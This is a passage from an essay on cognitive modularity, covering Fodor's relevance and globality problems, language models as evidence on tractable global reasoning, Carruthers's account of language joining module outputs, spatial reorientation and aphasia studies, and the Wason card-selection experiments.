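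Any search of this kind will sometimes miss what matters, as Gick and Holyoak's students did when they failed to connect the fortress with the tumour. Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, treats such failures as evidence that people revise their beliefs with modules and heuristics, which keep the work manageable but cause systematic errors. Some false beliefs should then be almost impossible to correct. He thinks certain delusions are examples, such as the Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them.

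We can infer little about the number of reasoning mechanisms from errors in general, because a single reasoner that takes shortcuts would make them too. A false belief that survives all contrary evidence, in someone who reasons well about other things, fits the modular view better. But an otherwise normal reasoner could also hold such a belief because they keep trying to explain a strange experience that keeps recurring.

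Clarke, who sympathises with evolutionary psychology, uses the worry about overload against Fodor. He argues that central systems would soon be overwhelmed if they had to think through every detail of daily life, and that much of this work must therefore happen without them. But he also accepts that people make inferences that draw on many subjects, and he concludes that the mind cannot be completely modular.

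### Simplicity and the collapsing star

Fodor's 2000 book contains another argument, the globality problem, which Ludwig and Schneider (2008) distinguish from the relevance problem in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*. The relevance problem is that finding the right beliefs might take too long. The globality problem is that some properties that affect thinking, such as simplicity, might not depend on the form of individual representations. If so, computation of the familiar kind could not respond to those properties, however much time or memory it had.

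Fodor reasoned that a representation has the same form wherever it occurs. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow is the same in a plan to sail as in a plan to drive, but it complicates only the plan to sail. He claimed that if a thought's simplicity depended on its form, adding the thought would have to change the simplicity of every plan by the same amount. It does not, so he concluded that simplicity does not depend on form.

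Ludwig and Schneider reply that Fodor confused what a thing contributes with the effect of its contribution. A gram of matter added to the Moon makes almost no difference to the Moon's size, but the same gram added to a star on the brink of collapse could make an enormous difference, because the effect depends on what was already there. Fodor had used a similar example himself. Adding "John loves Mary" to a text makes an even word count odd and an odd one even, but the sentence contributes three words in both cases.

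They add that Fodor's definition of simplicity contradicts his claim that a belief's simplicity depends on the theory. He defined a belief's simplicity as whatever determines how much the belief would complicate any given theory. If a property does this for every theory, the belief has that property regardless of the theory.

Ludwig and Schneider also consider a repaired version of the argument, in which beliefs and plans are simple in the same sense and their simplicity must therefore add up. They reply with an example about shapes, where a shape with fewer sides counts as simpler. If you fit a square into the notch of an L, the six-sided figure becomes a four-sided one. If you attach the same square to the side of a rectangle, the number of sides goes up. Simplicity doesn't add up in this example, even though the simplicity of the whole shape depends entirely on its parts and how they fit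 together.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that computation could never respond to simplicity. It does not explain how people judge simplicity or show that they do it by computation, and Ludwig and Schneider regard both as questions for further research. They treat the relevance problem the same way. In *Yes, it does*, Schneider calls it a serious research issue that does not justify Fodor's gloom about cognitive science.

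In *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, the philosopher Robert Wilson (2004) also doubts Fodor's description of thinking. Fodor supports it partly by pointing out that rational people prefer simpler theories and do not abandon beliefs without reason. Wilson answers that we cannot learn from standards of rationality whether people meet them. People do make judgments about simplicity, but he finds it unclear why that would show their thinking responds to all their beliefs at once.

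### How closely beliefs depend on one another

Both original arguments also assume that people's knowledge is so densely connected that nobody could reason about one part without dealing with the rest. Researchers can test something close to this with Bayesian networks, in which points represent uncertain facts and arrows connect those that depend directly on one another.

Missing arrows save a great deal of work. A full table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no questions has 2<sup>30</sup> entries, more than a billion. If each answer depends directly on at most two others, 120 numbers are enough to specify the same table. The computation needed to draw conclusions from a network depends mainly on the size of its largest clique, the biggest group of points that are all linked to one another after certain extra links are added, so even a huge network can be manageable if its cliques are small.

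In *Is Holism A Problem For Inductive Inference?*, Bertolero and Griffiths (2014) studied how clique size grows in a network of everyday concepts. The network came from ConceptNet, a database of facts contributed online by volunteers, such as "eating is motivated by survival". After discarding poorly rated facts, they had 25,561 concepts and 33,768 links. They then simulated learning by building up the network, adding either concepts or links at random. In both cases, the largest clique at first grew roughly in step with the network and then more slowly. The computation required for inference therefore grew more slowly than exponentially.

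They conclude that holism, the dependence of everything on everything else, may not make this kind of inference intractable, but they admit that the largest clique stayed big enough to be a serious computational challenge. The amount of computation can double with every member added to that clique, so slow growth helps little if the clique is already large. It is also doubtful that the links in ConceptNet match the way people use one fact as evidence for another. Still, the study shows that a body of knowledge can connect every subject without connecting everything equally closely, which is enough to put Fodor's assumption in doubt.

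The network fell into clear clusters, with many links inside each and few between them. Network scientists call this modularity, but it describes how knowledge is connected, not the mind's mechanisms. A single reasoner could use the clusters by staying within the relevant one most of the time and following a link out when necessary.

### What language models add

*On Fodor's Problem* cites the state of AI in support of Carruthers's view. It reports that nearly everyone in the field took modular design for granted, and that neural networks without localised representations had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns. Large language models have since made this evidence out of date. They are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, and they can answer questions about almost any subject and connect one subject with another. Such a model can explain, when asked about Fodor's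 robot, that dialling ties up the telephone line but does not change Mary's number, although no programmer gave it a list of beliefs to check.

Most of these models use a design called the transformer. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of many rounds, it compares every token with those before it and uses what it learned in training to give more weight to the ones likely to matter. Each round requires about half a million comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for one of 10,000. Making the text ten times longer therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons, which is a lot of computation but far slower growth than 2<sup>n</sup>. What the model learned in training is spread over billions of numerical settings, and it calculates with these rather than looking up facts one by one.

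This is strong evidence against the premise that only encapsulated systems are tractable. In the basic design, a token about botany can affect how the system processes a token about astronomy, yet the system still answers in seconds. It does not examine every combination of facts, and like a person it can miss one that matters.

Fodor's position survives in part. He was criticising computation that applies rules to symbols according to their form, and a transformer does not obviously work like that, even though it runs on an ordinary digital computer. He could say that language models succeeded by giving up the kind of computation he had criticised. But he also doubted that neural networks could cope with global thinking, and the models' success is evidence against that doubt. It also weakens any argument that, because early AI failed, no machine would ever pick out what is relevant. It is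 weaker evidence against his "First Law" that global processes are the hardest to understand, because engineers can build these models without being able to explain in detail how a model identifies what matters in a particular case.

Language models show that a mind could be computable without being encapsulated, but the human mind may not be like that. The models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and there is no good reason to suppose that a brain compares each word it hears with all the earlier ones. A person may search memory more narrowly, guided by a few cues.

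Language models also do not settle how many mechanisms the mind uses to reason, or even how many they use themselves. Training can produce specialised circuits inside a single network, and many recent models pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A model that plans a journey and a dinner party equally well might use the same internal process for both or a different one for each, and researchers would have to look inside it to find out.

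## How separate modules could produce thoughts that cross subjects

A mind made only of modules must route each piece of information to a module that can use it. It must also combine the modules' outputs, because people have thoughts that no single module could produce. Carruthers describes someone who thinks about thoughts, then horses, then a landslide, and then wonders what led from one to the next. That last thought combines psychology, biology and physics. Critics doubt that a massively modular mind could either route information or combine outputs without a central system.

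### Sorting triangles from squares

Fodor called the first difficulty the input problem. Clarke sets out the argument as it appears in Fodor's 2000 book, which imagines a mind with only two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for thinking about squares. Each module switches on when it meets a representation with the right label. Something has to attach the labels, and there are two possibilities:

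- One mechanism examines every representation and labels some as triangles and others as squares. It deals with both shapes, so it is less specialised than the modules it serves, and the mind is not equally modular throughout.
- Two mechanisms attach the labels, one for each shape. Something must then decide which representations go to which labeller, and the same choice arises again, without end.

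The senses could stop this regress if they did the sorting. Fodor thinks that might work for perception, but not for the mechanism that Cosmides and Tooby propose for detecting cheats. That mechanism should switch on only in a social exchange, where someone who takes a benefit owes something in return. Social exchanges have no colour, shape or sound in common. People recognise them from subtle cues, and Fodor doubts that an encapsulated mechanism could recognise them reliably.

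Even if the argument succeeds, it has little bearing on planning. The mechanism that attaches the labels could do nothing more than route information. Its existence would refute the claim that every mechanism is equally specialised, but it would not be a general-purpose reasoner.

### Enzymes in a common pool

The anthropologist Clark Barrett denies that a modular mind needs a sorter. In *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (Barrett, 2005), he compares modules to enzymes, the proteins that drive particular chemical reactions in cells. A cell contains many kinds of molecule mixed together, but each enzyme binds only to molecules that fit it. The enzyme changes them and releases the products, which other enzymes may then pick up.

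Modules could work in the same way. The senses and memory would put their results in a common pool, and each module would take whatever matched its template, process it and return the result. Modules could also tag items, which would change how other modules treated them. In Barrett and Kurzban's simpler comparison, light and sound both reach the eyes and the ears, but eyes process only light and ears only sound, so nothing has to direct each to the right organ.

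This is a good answer to the regress, because a device that responds to only one kind of item can find its own inputs. The drawback is that every module must have access to the whole pool. Barrett's modules are specialised in what they process and how they process it, but unlike Fodor's, they are not cut off from the rest of the mind's information.

### Is the pool a central system?

The pool resembles Fodor's central systems in one way, since it brings together information on all subjects. But if it only makes results available, as an office noticeboard does, it does no planning and fails the fourth requirement.

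Whatever attaches the tags might still contain a central system. A molecule has its shape before it reaches an enzyme, but a remark isn't already tagged as part of a social exchange when someone hears it. "I'll get the next one" is an offer to pay if a friend says it in a pub, and a decision to wait if a stranger says it at a bus stop. Barrett could reply that several simple devices add tags in stages, one for the place, another for the relationship between the people, and so on. That might work for common situations, but almost any fact could change what a remark means, so the problem of finding the relevant facts remains even without the infinite regress.

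Modules may also produce conflicting outputs. One might classify a piece of cheese as food while another classifies it as spoiled. Modules could compete without central control, as enzymes compete for molecules, with the strongest response winning. This competition could settle whether to eat the cheese, but it is harder to see how it could put twenty steps of a journey in the right order unless one of the competing modules was a planner.

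*Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) objects that the model escapes the regress only with serious drawbacks and cannot explain thinking that depends on many beliefs at once. It argues that such thinking requires modules to communicate, which the model allows, and to respond to what representations mean as well as to their form, which the model does not allow. The second condition seems too strict. An ordinary computer responds only to form, yet we can design it so that its results fit what the representations mean. If the objection worked, it would count equally against a single general reasoner that was a computer of this kind.

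A more serious gap in the enzyme model is that putting two results in the same pool does not make them one thought.

### The long blue wall

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this gap the domain integration problem. Suppose one module processes the shapes of rooms and represents a toy as being in a corner with a long wall on the left. Another processes colours and represents the toy as being by the blue wall. A person can think that the toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left, although neither module could produce that thought.

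Some combinations may have their own modules. In the McGurk effect, people who hear one speech sound while watching a mouth make another report a sound different from the one played. The system for understanding speech evidently uses both sight and sound. But people can combine almost any two subjects, and evolution could not have produced a separate module for every pair.

Carruthers proposes that language does the combining. Carruthers (2002), in *The cognitive functions of language*, contrasts this with the usual view in cognitive science, that language only carries messages into and out of the mind. He doesn't hold that all thinking takes place in words. In his view, a module can think about its own subject without them, and sentences are needed to join the results of different modules. *On Fodor's Problem* describes the process, which goes roughly like this:

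1. The shape module and the colour module each produce a thought.
2. The language faculty turns both into sentences. It already receives the results of all such modules, because people can report them in speech.
3. The two sentences refer to the same toy and the same wall, so the language faculty can merge them by putting the word "blue" into a free slot before "wall".
4. The person says the new sentence silently. Imaging studies find that inner speech involves brain areas for understanding speech as well as areas for producing it, so the sentence comes back in as if the person had heard it.
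5. The comprehension system builds a model of what the sentence describes, in a form like that of perception. All the modules can use this model, and their new results start the cycle again.

The proposal requires few extra mechanisms, because people need a language faculty and an imagination anyway. It also explains why human thought is more flexible than that of other animals. However, it gives up part of the original thesis. In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers accepts that the arena in which these sentences produce beliefs and decisions is not modular, though he thinks it is built entirely out of modules.

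The third step assumes much of what the proposal has to explain. To merge the sentences, the language faculty must treat the long wall and the blue wall as the same wall. Carruthers suggests that links to current perception or recent memory make this possible. But if perception and memory already keep track of one wall that is both long and blue, the mind has joined shape and colour before it forms a sentence. The fifth step raises a similar doubt, because the modules use a picture-like model of the room, and a mind that could build this model directly would not need the sentence. Experiments on disoriented people can help to show whether the mind needs it.

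### Finding a toy in a rectangular room

These experiments began with Ken Cheng's 1986 report that disoriented rats in a rectangular box often looked for food in the corner diagonally opposite the correct one, even when markings and smells distinguished the two corners. Cheng concluded that rats find their bearings with a module that uses only the shape of their surroundings.

Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke tested people in the same way, and *Modularity and development* (1996) gives their fullest account. A child aged between 18 and 24 months watched an experimenter hide a toy in one corner of a 4-by-6-foot room. The child's parent then turned the child round several times, with the child's eyes covered, until the child was disoriented. The child then looked for the toy.

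A child who remembered nothing would choose the correct corner a quarter of the time. Using the shape of the room can raise this to half. If the toy is in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short one on the right, the opposite corner looks the same, but the other two do not. When all the walls were white, children and adults searched mainly in the two matching corners, about equally often. In a second version, one short wall was blue, so anyone who combined its colour with the room's shape could pick the correct corner every time. Adults did this, but the children still divided their searches between the two matching corners.

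The children could use such cues to find hidden objects when they had kept their bearings, so they had not simply failed to notice colours. Hermer and Spelke concluded that young children, like rats, reorient with an encapsulated module. In later work, children began to use the blue wall at around the age when they could describe places with words such as "left" and "right", which suggested that language let them combine the two kinds of information.

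Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson looked for a direct effect of language in *Sources of flexibility in human cognition* (1999). Adults did the same task with a blue wall while repeating a recorded passage aloud as they heard it (speech shadowing). Like the toddlers, they searched about equally in the correct corner and the opposite one. Adults who instead clapped along with a recorded rhythm, a task meant to be at least as demanding, still used the blue wall. If the two groups differed because shadowing kept the language faculty too busy to form a phrase such as "left of the blue wall", the result supports Carruthers's proposal well.

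### Larger rooms and minds without language

The children's failure depended on the size of the room. Learmonth, Nadel and Newcombe, in *Children's use of landmarks* (2002), tested the same young children in the original 4-by-6-foot space and in one measuring 8 by 12 feet. The children combined the room's shape with the coloured wall only in the large room. An earlier study by Learmonth, Newcombe and Huttenlocher had found that toddlers under two could also use landmarks in the large room. The size of a room does not affect whether a child knows the word "left", so children can evidently combine the two kinds of information without it. A distant wall may be a better guide to direction than a nearby one, and a larger room gives children more chance to move about.

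Ratliff and Newcombe re-examined the shadowing result in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008). Shadowing speech had the original effect when people did not know what the task would be, but not when they received explicit instructions. A nonverbal spatial task interfered at least as much as shadowing did. In a larger room, neither task stopped people from using the coloured wall. Shadowing may therefore have interfered by taking up attention or memory, and clapping may not have been a close enough match.

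Other animals can do the task too. Sovrano, Bisazza and Vallortigara trained small freshwater fish to find the exit from a rectangular tank, and the fish used both the tank's shape and a blue wall. The fish needed many trials, whereas people need only one, so the fish may have learned in a different way. Still, the study shows that an animal can respond to both shape and colour without language.

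In *Reorientation and landmark-guided search by young children*, Lee, Shusterman and Spelke (2006) defend the module by arguing that children use two separate processes. One uses the shape of the space to work out which way the child is facing, and the other links landmarks directly to hidden objects. A child in the rectangular room might use the room's shape to rule out two corners, then choose whichever of the other two is next to something blue. The child would end up at the correct corner even though each process used only one kind of information.

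This reply defends encapsulation but weakens the case that language combines information from different modules. If two processes working in turn can produce the right search, even adults could succeed in the blue-walled room without combining the wall's length and colour in one thought. Work on mice supports this division of labour. In *Place recognition and heading retrieval are mediated by dissociable cognitive systems in mice*, Julian and colleagues (2015) used two chambers that the mice could tell apart by their markings. The mice used the markings to recognise which chamber they were in, but relied only on its shape to work out which way they were facing. Their searches depended on both kinds of information, although they had no language to combine them.

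### Signers in Nicaragua

Better evidence that language matters comes from Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created after new schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s. Its first users had fewer consistent ways of describing positions than later learners. *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition* (Pyers, Shusterman, Senghas, Spelke and Emmorey, 2010) compared adults who were among the first users with adults who had learned the language at a similar age about ten years later.

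The later learners were better at finding a hidden object after being disoriented in a room with a coloured wall, and at finding an object hidden in a box that was turned while they could not see it. The earlier learners did worse despite having more years of practice with the language. Across the whole sample, people who marked left and right more consistently did better in the room. Success with the box was instead associated with how consistently people mentioned the object used as a reference point.

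That match between particular expressions and particular skills is hard to explain by general differences between the groups. But the samples were small, and the researchers could not assign people to the groups. The study also leaves it unclear when language helps. Learning the sign for "left" might teach someone to pay attention to left and right, which they could then do without signing to themselves. Carruthers's account depends on the stronger claim that sentences join the information at the moment of thinking. In *Relations between language and thought*, Gleitman and Papafragou (2013) review evidence on space, number, colour and other subjects, and conclude that language affects how people process information at the time but does not alter their underlying concepts. On their view, a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" would help people remember, but they could do without it.

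### Thinking after the loss of language

People with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, provide a more direct test. If people need sentences to combine information from separate modules, someone who can no longer form sentences should search the blue-walled room as a toddler does. In *Language and spatial reorientation* (2010), Bek, Blades, Siegal and Varley found that people with severe aphasia could still combine the shape of the space with a landmark. This is the most damaging single result for the original proposal, because it concerns the kind of combination the proposal was meant to explain.

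Arithmetic can also survive the loss of grammar. Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men whose aphasia left them unable to use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. They could still subtract and divide, where the order of the numbers matters, and do calculations with brackets. Carruthers can accept this result because arithmetic may have its own module, and he holds that language is needed only to combine thoughts about different subjects.

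Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson review the evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). They argue that people with severe aphasia can reason about causes, solve arithmetic problems and work out what others think, and that no form of thought tested so far requires language. In healthy people, the brain areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all to arithmetic, logic and several other kinds of problem, many of which engage the multiple-demand network instead. Fedorenko and her colleagues add that language is not sufficient for thought, because some people have good language but serious difficulties with reasoning.

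In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought...*, Kean and colleagues (2025) have since extended this to formal logic. Healthy adults solved logic problems without engaging the brain's language areas, and people with severe aphasia could also solve such problems.

Not all the results agree. In *Is problem solving dependent on language?* (2005), Baldo and colleagues tested whether stroke patients could discover a hidden rule for sorting cards and adapt when it changed. Patients whose language was more impaired did worse, and so did healthy people when they had to keep repeating a sound. One explanation is that people use inner speech to keep track of rules. Another is that strokes that damage language areas often also damage neighbouring areas that matter for reasoning. Neither explanation implies that people can combine subjects only by using sentences.

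Aphasia usually affects adults who have used language for decades, so this evidence cannot rule out that language was necessary for acquiring an ability. But it counts strongly against the claim that adults need to form a sentence whenever they combine information from different modules.

### From sentences to images

Carruthers later gave language a smaller role, treating sentences in *The Centered Mind* (2015) as one of several kinds of mental content that can bring information together. His summary, *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking*, starts with attention, which boosts activity in sensory areas of the brain. What a person attends to then becomes available to many other systems at once, including those for memory, emotion, inference and decisions. Carruthers calls this global broadcasting.

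Abstract concepts can join the broadcast only by becoming part of a sensory image. An image of a palm tree on a golden beach, for example, carries the concepts of palm tree, beach and gold along with the colours and shapes. Inner speech is an image of the sound of words, and a high-jumper who rehearses a jump has an image of how the movement will feel. A person could therefore picture the long blue wall without describing it. This version fits the evidence from aphasia much better. It also makes the integration problem part of the more general problem of how the brain binds features together. When a reader asked how concepts become part of an image, Carruthers replied that he wished he knew, since nobody has a full theory of binding.

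The new theory also includes a fuller account of what controls the cycle. Decisions to move attention, or to rehearse one action or sentence and not another, make images come and go. Carruthers holds that these decisions and the goals behind them are unconscious, and he subtitles the book's last chapter "The conscious mind as marionette". His article *On central cognition* (2014) denies that the mind has any workspace in which goals, decisions or intentions are active.

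A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with a traveller in Berlin who has to get to the airport. The faster route involves two changes and the slower route only one. Changing trains makes the traveller anxious, so they choose the slower route. On the ordinary view, the goal of getting to the airport by public transport is part of their conscious reflection. According to Carruthers, the goal stays outside that reflection and produces a stand-in, such as the silent sentence "I'd like to take public transport".

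The reviewer doubts that the evidence shows that goals are themselves sensory or must stay outside conscious reflection. It may show only that a goal needs help from sensory areas to enter conscious reflection, much as a speaker may need a microphone to be heard throughout a hall.

### Could the cycle be a general-purpose reasoner?

Carruthers's cycle meets the first two requirements fairly well. In his later theory, all subjects share a single workspace, which can hold anything a person can put into words or pictures. A person could use the same cycle to think about the trip to the airport and a dispute with a neighbour.

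It is less clear that the cycle takes its goal as an input. It does respond to changes of goal, since a person asked to imagine a green dragon will do so, and will switch to a beach on request. But if Carruthers is right, goals act on the cycle from outside, and his theory leaves open whether they do so through one channel or many. If dozens of systems pull attention towards different things, there may be no single place where changing a goal would redirect the whole process. If the reviewer is right and goals can enter the workspace themselves, the cycle is closer to Wentworth's retargetable search.

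The fourth requirement, doing much of the planning, is the hardest to meet. Broadcasting the thought of the slower route lets other systems evaluate it but does not compare the routes. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers added a mechanism that generates new sentences for the mind to consider, and suggested that people judge these sentences partly by the standards they use for other people's testimony. Generating and judging possibilities is a good part of planning, but on this account several mechanisms share that work.

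According to *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, another summary of the later theory, people learn much of the method they use in slow, reflective thinking. Such thinking consists of searching memory, attending to what comes up and rehearsing it. How well it goes depends partly on what the psychologist Keith Stanovich calls mindware, the rules and procedures a person has learned. Examples include multiplication tables, a principle from a logic course, the advice to sleep on a problem, and the practice of consulting a chicken's entrails.

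A person might also learn a general way of planning, such as dealing with the tightest constraint first, and apply it to groceries, trains and parties. The cycle would then come close to being a general-purpose reasoner, with a shared procedure and a workspace in which to run it. Carruthers's theory allows for this, but also for someone who has learned only separate procedures for shopping and travel, and who uses the same workspace without having such a reasoner.

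## What the card-selection experiments show

A trip to the airport involves too many steps to show which mechanism does which part of the thinking. Psychologists testing whether people reason the same way about every subject have mostly used a much smaller problem, the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. The task has produced the best-known evidence for a specialised reasoning mechanism.

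### Four cards and a rule

In the abstract version, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, B, 2 and 5. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other. Which cards would you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

The answer is the A and the 5. Only a card that combines an A with a number other than 2 would break the rule. The A might have the wrong number on its back, and the 5 might have an A. The B is irrelevant because the rule covers only cards with an A. The 2 is irrelevant too, because the rule allows a card with a B and a 2. Sperber and Girotto (2002) report in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* that more than 80 per cent of people get this wrong. They tend to choose the A and the 2, or only the A.

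Now suppose you are a police officer in a bar, checking that everyone who is drinking beer is over 18. Each card stands for a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the cards show beer, Coke, 24 and 16. You need to turn over the beer card to see how old the drinker is, and the 16 to see what that customer is drinking. The other two cards don't matter, because a 24-year-old may drink anything and Coke has no age limit. The problem has the same form as the first, but about three-quarters of people solve it.

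In the 1980s most psychologists thought people did better on the drinking-age rule because it was familiar. Most people have come across under-age drinkers, the explanation went, so they easily think of the case that would break the rule. But familiar topics did not reliably help. Rules about which transport people take to which city improved performance in some experiments and made no difference in others.

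### Cassava root and tattoos

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, proposed that the drinking rule is easy because breaking it is a form of cheating. A cheat takes the benefit of a social exchange without meeting the requirement that goes with it. Cosmides and Tooby (2015), in *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, quote Nisa, a !Kung woman who would refuse food to someone who never gave her any. Since exchange cannot evolve among creatures that fail to notice cheats, Cosmides expected people to have a mechanism for finding them. It would direct attention to anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who has not met the requirement, however strange they are.

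To rule out familiarity as an explanation, Cosmides invented a tribe with the rule that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava root is a scarce aphrodisiac, only married men have tattoos, and the elders want to keep the root from bachelors, who are tempted to cheat. In the other, the tattooed men live where cassava grows, and the reader checks whether the rule describes what people eat. In both stories, the correct cards are the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo.

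Twenty-four Harvard students each solved four problems. On the unfamiliar rule about an exchange, 75 per cent chose the correct cards, compared with 21 per cent on an unfamiliar rule that only described people's habits. The students also did better on the exchange than on a familiar rule about transport (46 per cent) or an abstract rule (25 per cent). When another 24 students read about a private bargain instead of a tribal law, 71 per cent chose correctly on the exchange rule and 25 per cent on the unfamiliar descriptive rule. These results are strong evidence against the familiarity explanation, since the students had no experience of either unfamiliar rule.

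Cosmides tested whether stories about exchange just help people to think logically by switching the two halves of the rule to read "If a man has a tattoo on his face, he eats cassava root." Taken literally, only a tattooed man who eats something else could break this rule, so a logician would check the tattooed man and the man eating other food. Someone looking for cheats would still check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. In two experiments, 67 and 75 per cent of students chose the possible cheats, and only one student out of 48 gave the logician's answer.

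These students were evidently not applying logic to the literal sentence, but they may still have been using general reasoning. Cosmides accepts that readers take the switched rule to mean that a tattooed man *may* eat cassava root, and she attributes the "may" to the specialised mechanism. But anyone who had followed the story could infer it, because the elders are rationing the root, not forcing it on married men. A general reasoner who understood the law this way would also check the possible cheats.

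### Employers and employees

Gigerenzer and Hug (1992), in *Domain-specific reasoning*, repeated the basic comparison with 93 students at the University of Konstanz in Germany and found the same gap, but with higher scores overall. When the unfamiliar rule was about an exchange, 94 per cent were correct, compared with 44 per cent when it was not. They then asked whether people only need to recognise a rule as an exchange, or whether they also have to be looking for cheats.

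One rule required hikers who stayed overnight in a mountain hut in the Alps to bring firewood up from the valley. When students took the part of a guard looking for hikers who had broken the rule, 89 per cent chose the correct cards. Only 53 per cent chose correctly when they took the part of a visitor wondering whether the hut had such a rule at all. Results were similar for three other familiar rules, so recognising an exchange is not enough to produce the higher success rate.

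One experiment kept the rule and the cards the same but changed the reader's role. The rule was that employees who work at the weekend get a day off during the week. An employee worried about being cheated should check the colleague who worked at the weekend and the colleague who got no day off, and 75 per cent of students in that role did so. An employer should check the person who did not work at the weekend and the person who took a day off, and 61 per cent of students in that role did so. Only 15 per cent of the "employers" gave the answer most popular with the "employees". Rules about pensions and heating subsidies produced much the same reversal.

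No theory on which people apply the same logic to the sentence alone can explain this. But a bargain creates two obligations, and anyone with ordinary knowledge of work would know which one an employer worries about. In Samuels's library model, one general mechanism could look up that knowledge and use it to choose the cards.

The cheater-detection theory also failed to predict one result. Under a version of the German rule that sealed letters need a more expensive stamp, the post office cannot cheat the sender, so the theory predicts that students in the sender's role would not favour any particular pair of cards. Yet 28 per cent chose the unsealed letter and the expensive stamp, as if looking for wasted postage, so people seem to notice some costs that don't involve cheating. Gigerenzer and Hug say that none of the theories they tested implied the students' choice.

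### Permission

In 1985 the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a broader explanation, in which people use general learning to acquire a schema from experience. The schema is a small set of inference rules for situations in which someone must satisfy a precondition before taking an action. One rule is that if the precondition is not satisfied, the action must not be taken. This rule directs people to the card they usually miss. The schema would cover cheating, but also regulations that have nothing to do with exchange.

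Their first experiment used problems with rules about stamps on sealed letters and about cholera on immigration forms. Between 55 and 60 per cent of people solved these problems when they saw only the rule, and 85 to 90 per cent did when they also read the reason for it. In the second experiment, the rule was that anyone who wants to take action A must first satisfy precondition P. This rule mentioned no particular benefit or cost, yet 61 per cent solved the problem, compared with 19 per cent when the rule was about letters and numbers.

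Cosmides objected that these rules were really exchanges, because permission normally concerns something a person wants and the precondition is usually something they would rather avoid. To test the two theories against each other, she wrote two stories around a rule that pupils assigned to a certain high school must live in a certain town. In one story, the school was better than its neighbour and living in the town was costly. In the other, the rule helped officials work out how many teachers each school needed. Stanford students solved the first version 75 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. For a similar pair of stories about cassava root, the figures were 80 and 45 per cent.

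If people reasoned with a permission schema, they should have done equally well on both stories, so these results count against that theory. But the two school stories differed in more than benefits and costs. The first hinted at deliberate cheating and the second at careless mistakes, and people may look harder for any kind of deliberate wrongdoing. Each group also had only 20 students.

People also do well on rules about safety, such as wearing a mask when working with toxic chemicals. Cheng and Holyoak's theory predicts this, because such a rule sets a precondition, even though it involves no exchange. Cosmides and her collaborators have proposed a second specialised mechanism, for managing hazards. They may be right, but a theory that adds a mechanism for each new kind of rule people handle well needs evidence that the mechanisms are separate.

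### Do the versions pose the same problem?

In an appendix to his 2000 book, Fodor objected that the abstract and social versions are different logical problems. In the abstract version, people have to work out whether a conditional statement is true. In the social version, the police officer in the bar takes it for granted that beer drinkers have to be over 18 and checks whether the customers comply. If checking compliance is easier than testing a statement, people will do better on the social version even without a mechanism for detecting cheats.

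This criticism is fair for some of the comparisons. The guard at the mountain hut checked whether hikers had obeyed a rule, while the visitor tested a guess that the rule existed. The two cassava stories in Cosmides's first experiment differ in the same way.

Other results are harder for Fodor to explain. Cosmides's abstract problem also used a regulation. In one version, a school clerk had to check that students with a certain letter rating had a certain number on their documents. Only 12 to 33 per cent of students solved problems of this kind across her first four experiments. The high school rule was a regulation in both stories, yet performance dropped from 75 per cent in one to 30 per cent in the other. Checking compliance is therefore not always easy, though it may account for part of the difference between the letter and beer problems.

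### Relevance

In 1995 Sperber, Cara and Girotto argued that people hardly reason about the cards. As people read the problem, they form a sense of which facts matter, and they choose the cards that seem relevant. If that is right, a writer should be able to make any version easy, provided the case that would break the rule is easy to picture and worth knowing about, and the rule is something a person might naturally say in that context.

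One card-selection experiment used a story about an imaginary country, Bagurstan, whose prince boasts that everyone of working age there has a job. Four cards each show a person's age or employment status. The case that would prove the prince wrong is easy to picture because it has a common name, "unemployed". It also matters, because the prince has abolished unemployment benefit. Seventy per cent of people correctly chose the person of working age and the person without a job. When the prince said instead that everyone over 65 was without a job, only 25 per cent chose correctly.

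In the Bagurstan problem, nobody takes a benefit without meeting a requirement, and the prince's claim is a statement that might be false, not a regulation that someone might break. People can therefore do well on a card-selection problem without using a cheater-detection mechanism or a permission schema, and when the problem is not the kind that Fodor thought was easier.

In a later study, Girotto and colleagues showed that the card-selection task can also be hard when the rule is a regulation. The rule was that travellers to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62 per cent of people chose the cards that could reveal a violation. When people read that the rule had lapsed and had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15 per cent chose those cards. Most in this condition chose the cards for the traveller to East Africa and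 the immunised traveller, who might have followed the rule needlessly.

Sperber and Girotto conclude that the selection task cannot show whether people have a cheater-detection mechanism, though they do not deny that one exists. They also attribute the sense of relevance to an evolved module for understanding what speakers mean. The dispute is therefore partly about which specialised mechanism explains the results, and evidence for the relevance explanation would not be evidence for a general-purpose reasoner.

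Cosmides and her collaborators replied that when two systems could deal with the same problem, the more specialised one should take over. People might use relevance in the Bagurstan problem and cheater detection in the tribe problem. That is possible, but then we cannot tell from a high score on an exchange rule alone which system produced it.

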